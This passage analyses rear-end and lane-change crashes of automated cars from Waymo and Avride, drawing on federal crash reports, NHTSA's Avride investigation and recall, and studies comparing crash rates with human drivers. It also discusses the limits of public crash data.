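
In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared how often automated cars hit the vehicle ahead with how often other vehicles hit them from behind. In the more serious rear-end crashes of driverless cars from 2021 to 2024, the automated car hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times another vehicle hit it. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. This suggests automated cars are good at avoiding the vehicle ahead, but the ratio would also fall if their driving caused others to hit them more often.

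Jang found that automated cars were stationary in 52% of rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars, so unusually frequent stops don't seem to explain the ratio. However, this comparison would not detect a car that merges too slowly, because that car is still moving.

### Crashes during a lane change

Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a June 2024 report about a crash involving a car from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The Waymo was travelling at 3 mph (about 1 m/s) in a left-turn lane in San Francisco when it signalled and began to move right into a gap in slow traffic. The car behind the gap accelerated, and its front corner hit the Waymo's rear corner. Nobody reported an injury.

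This crash closely matches the problem of a follower that does not yield, but its cause is unclear. The other driver may have sped up to keep the Waymo out, or may have been keeping up with the queue. Waymo's planner may have predicted that the driver would yield, or it may not have accounted for the driver. The report does not include the size of the gap, the other car's speed or the planner's prediction.

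A lane change can also lead to a crash between other vehicles. In May 2026, a car from Avride, another developer of automated cars, began merging into the middle lane of a Dallas street just as a second car entered that lane from the other side. The Avride car stopped to avoid a collision, and the vehicles behind it stopped too. One of them rear-ended another Avride car, according to the report that Platform Aeronaut reproduces. In October 2025, a Waymo in San Francisco stopped in its lane to wait for a lane change, and someone alleged that it had contributed to a collision between two SUVs.

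Abandoning a lane change halfway is also risky. In another report on Platform Aeronaut, a Waymo stopped partway between two lanes, and a pickup that had been waiting behind it hit its rear side while trying to pass. The report gives no reason for the stop.

### The Avride investigation and recall

The official investigation closest to an unsafe merge also concerns Avride. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the investigation on 6 May, lists 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, all with a human supervisor in the driving seat. Investigators watched videos in which Avride cars changed lanes "into the path of or directly into" nearby vehicles in the next lane. In other videos, the cars failed to avoid vehicles or objects ahead. NHTSA wrote that the crashes may indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". Avride responded that its incidents per mile had steadily fallen,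 according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*.

In August, Avride recalled the software on 223 vehicles. Avride states in the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), that the software could merge without yielding to a vehicle in the adjacent lane or keeping an adequate distance from it. Avride describes the cause only vaguely, saying that in some scenarios the system "may execute inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". Between January and March, Avride had already released updates that restricted sideways movements and blocked lane changes when the system detected a possible conflict.

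Several faults would fit this description. The planner may not have checked the vehicle behind, may have expected it to yield, or may have misjudged its position. The vehicle in the adjacent lane may also have been alongside rather than behind. Neither the recall nor the crash reports link any crash to a planner that ignored the vehicle behind. Avride also reviewed near misses and disengagements of the automated system. Those records might help identify the fault, but the filing does not include them.

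### The freeway crash of May 2024

A crash on Interstate 10 in Los Angeles could easily be mistaken for a merging collision. Shortly before 1 a.m. on 13 May 2024, a fast passenger car came up behind a Waymo with a test driver on board, and the car's front right corner hit the Waymo's rear left corner. A follower might hit a merging car in the same way, but the official report, which Platform Aeronaut reproduces, lists the Waymo's movement as "Proceeding Straight" and mentions no lane change on its part. The Waymo was behind a box truck at 34 mph (15 m/s). The passenger car had partly entered the next lane, perhaps to get past.

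Waymo put the other car's speed at about 86 mph in a 65 mph zone. The Machine Record, citing local news, says authorities believed speed was a factor but could not say which vehicle was at fault. If Waymo's figure is right, the cars were closing at 52 mph, or 23 m/s, about twice the closing speed in the running example. A driver who braked at 8 m/s² after a one-second reaction time would have needed 57 m to avoid contact. Even at the speed limit, the other car would have closed on the Waymo at 14 m/s, so the Waymo's low speed also contributed to the danger. The report does not explain that low speed, though the truck ahead may have been slow.

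The same crash appears twice in the federal data because a contractor, Transdev, also filed a report. Analysts have to remove such duplicates before counting crashes, and Jang reduced 3,031 reports to 2,668 distinct incidents. Analysts also have to check who was driving, because the data include a freeway crash in which a test driver was manually driving a Waymo as it changed lanes.

### Comparisons with human drivers

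Comparisons between automated cars and human drivers are more reliable for rear-end crashes in general than for merging. *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021) used Californian crash reports from 2014 to 2020 for automated cars and recordings from instrumented cars for human drivers. The recordings include minor crashes that the police never hear about.

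Goodall found that other vehicles hit automated cars from behind 17.2 times per million miles, compared with 3.6 times for human-driven cars. The rate for human-driven cars in urban areas was 6.6 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 16.0), so where companies tested their cars probably explains part of the difference. The automated cars were more likely to be hit when stopped than when moving, so Goodall suspected that the cause was where and when they stopped at intersections, more than sudden braking. The study did not record whether the car had recently changed lanes.

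More recent results are much better for automated cars overall. Waymo reports that its driverless cars have had 94% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) divides crashes over 56.7 million miles into eleven types, and Jang notes that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. But the overall crash rate could be low despite a problem with motorway merges if they make up a small part of the driving. In early 2026, Waymo's published comparison used human benchmarks for surface streets, not motorways.

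Jang's comparison of same-direction sideswipes is closer to lane changing, but its result depends on which crashes count as serious. Jang counts those that involved an injury, an airbag deployment or a tow. Sideswipes make up 2.2 times as large a share of driverless-car crashes as of human-driven ones if a tow of either vehicle counts, but 0.34 times as large a share if only a tow of the other vehicle counts.

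The first figure is probably too high, because companies tow automated cars that can't resume driving themselves, even when the damage is slight. The second figure does not show that driverless cars change lanes more safely, because it concerns the mix of crash types, not how often crashes happen. A sideswipe can also happen when the other vehicle changes lanes, or when neither does.

### Merges that leave no public record

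A poor merge may do harm without causing a collision. In the running example, if the car merges 25 m ahead of the follower, the follower has to brake harder than Regulation 157 allows, but the merge will not appear in the crash data if the cars never touch.

The data also omit the number of merges that went well. The road-safety institute IIHS points out in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive. The number of lane changes is even harder to find. Ten sideswipes would be a poor record over 100,000 lane changes but an excellent one over 100 million.

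The companies that operate the cars supply the written accounts and can leave out important facts. Jang found that in at least 20 of the 112 crashes in which an airbag deployed, the account did not mention the airbag. A company could omit an earlier lane change in the same way. The wording may also influence how readers assign blame. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact areas showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. When Jang had a language model read the written accounts, it identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only seven of these crashes.

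A developer that keeps the car's logs could compare how the planner predicted the vehicle behind would move during each merge with how it actually moved. It could also count how often that vehicle had to brake hard. Federal crash reports include neither measure.
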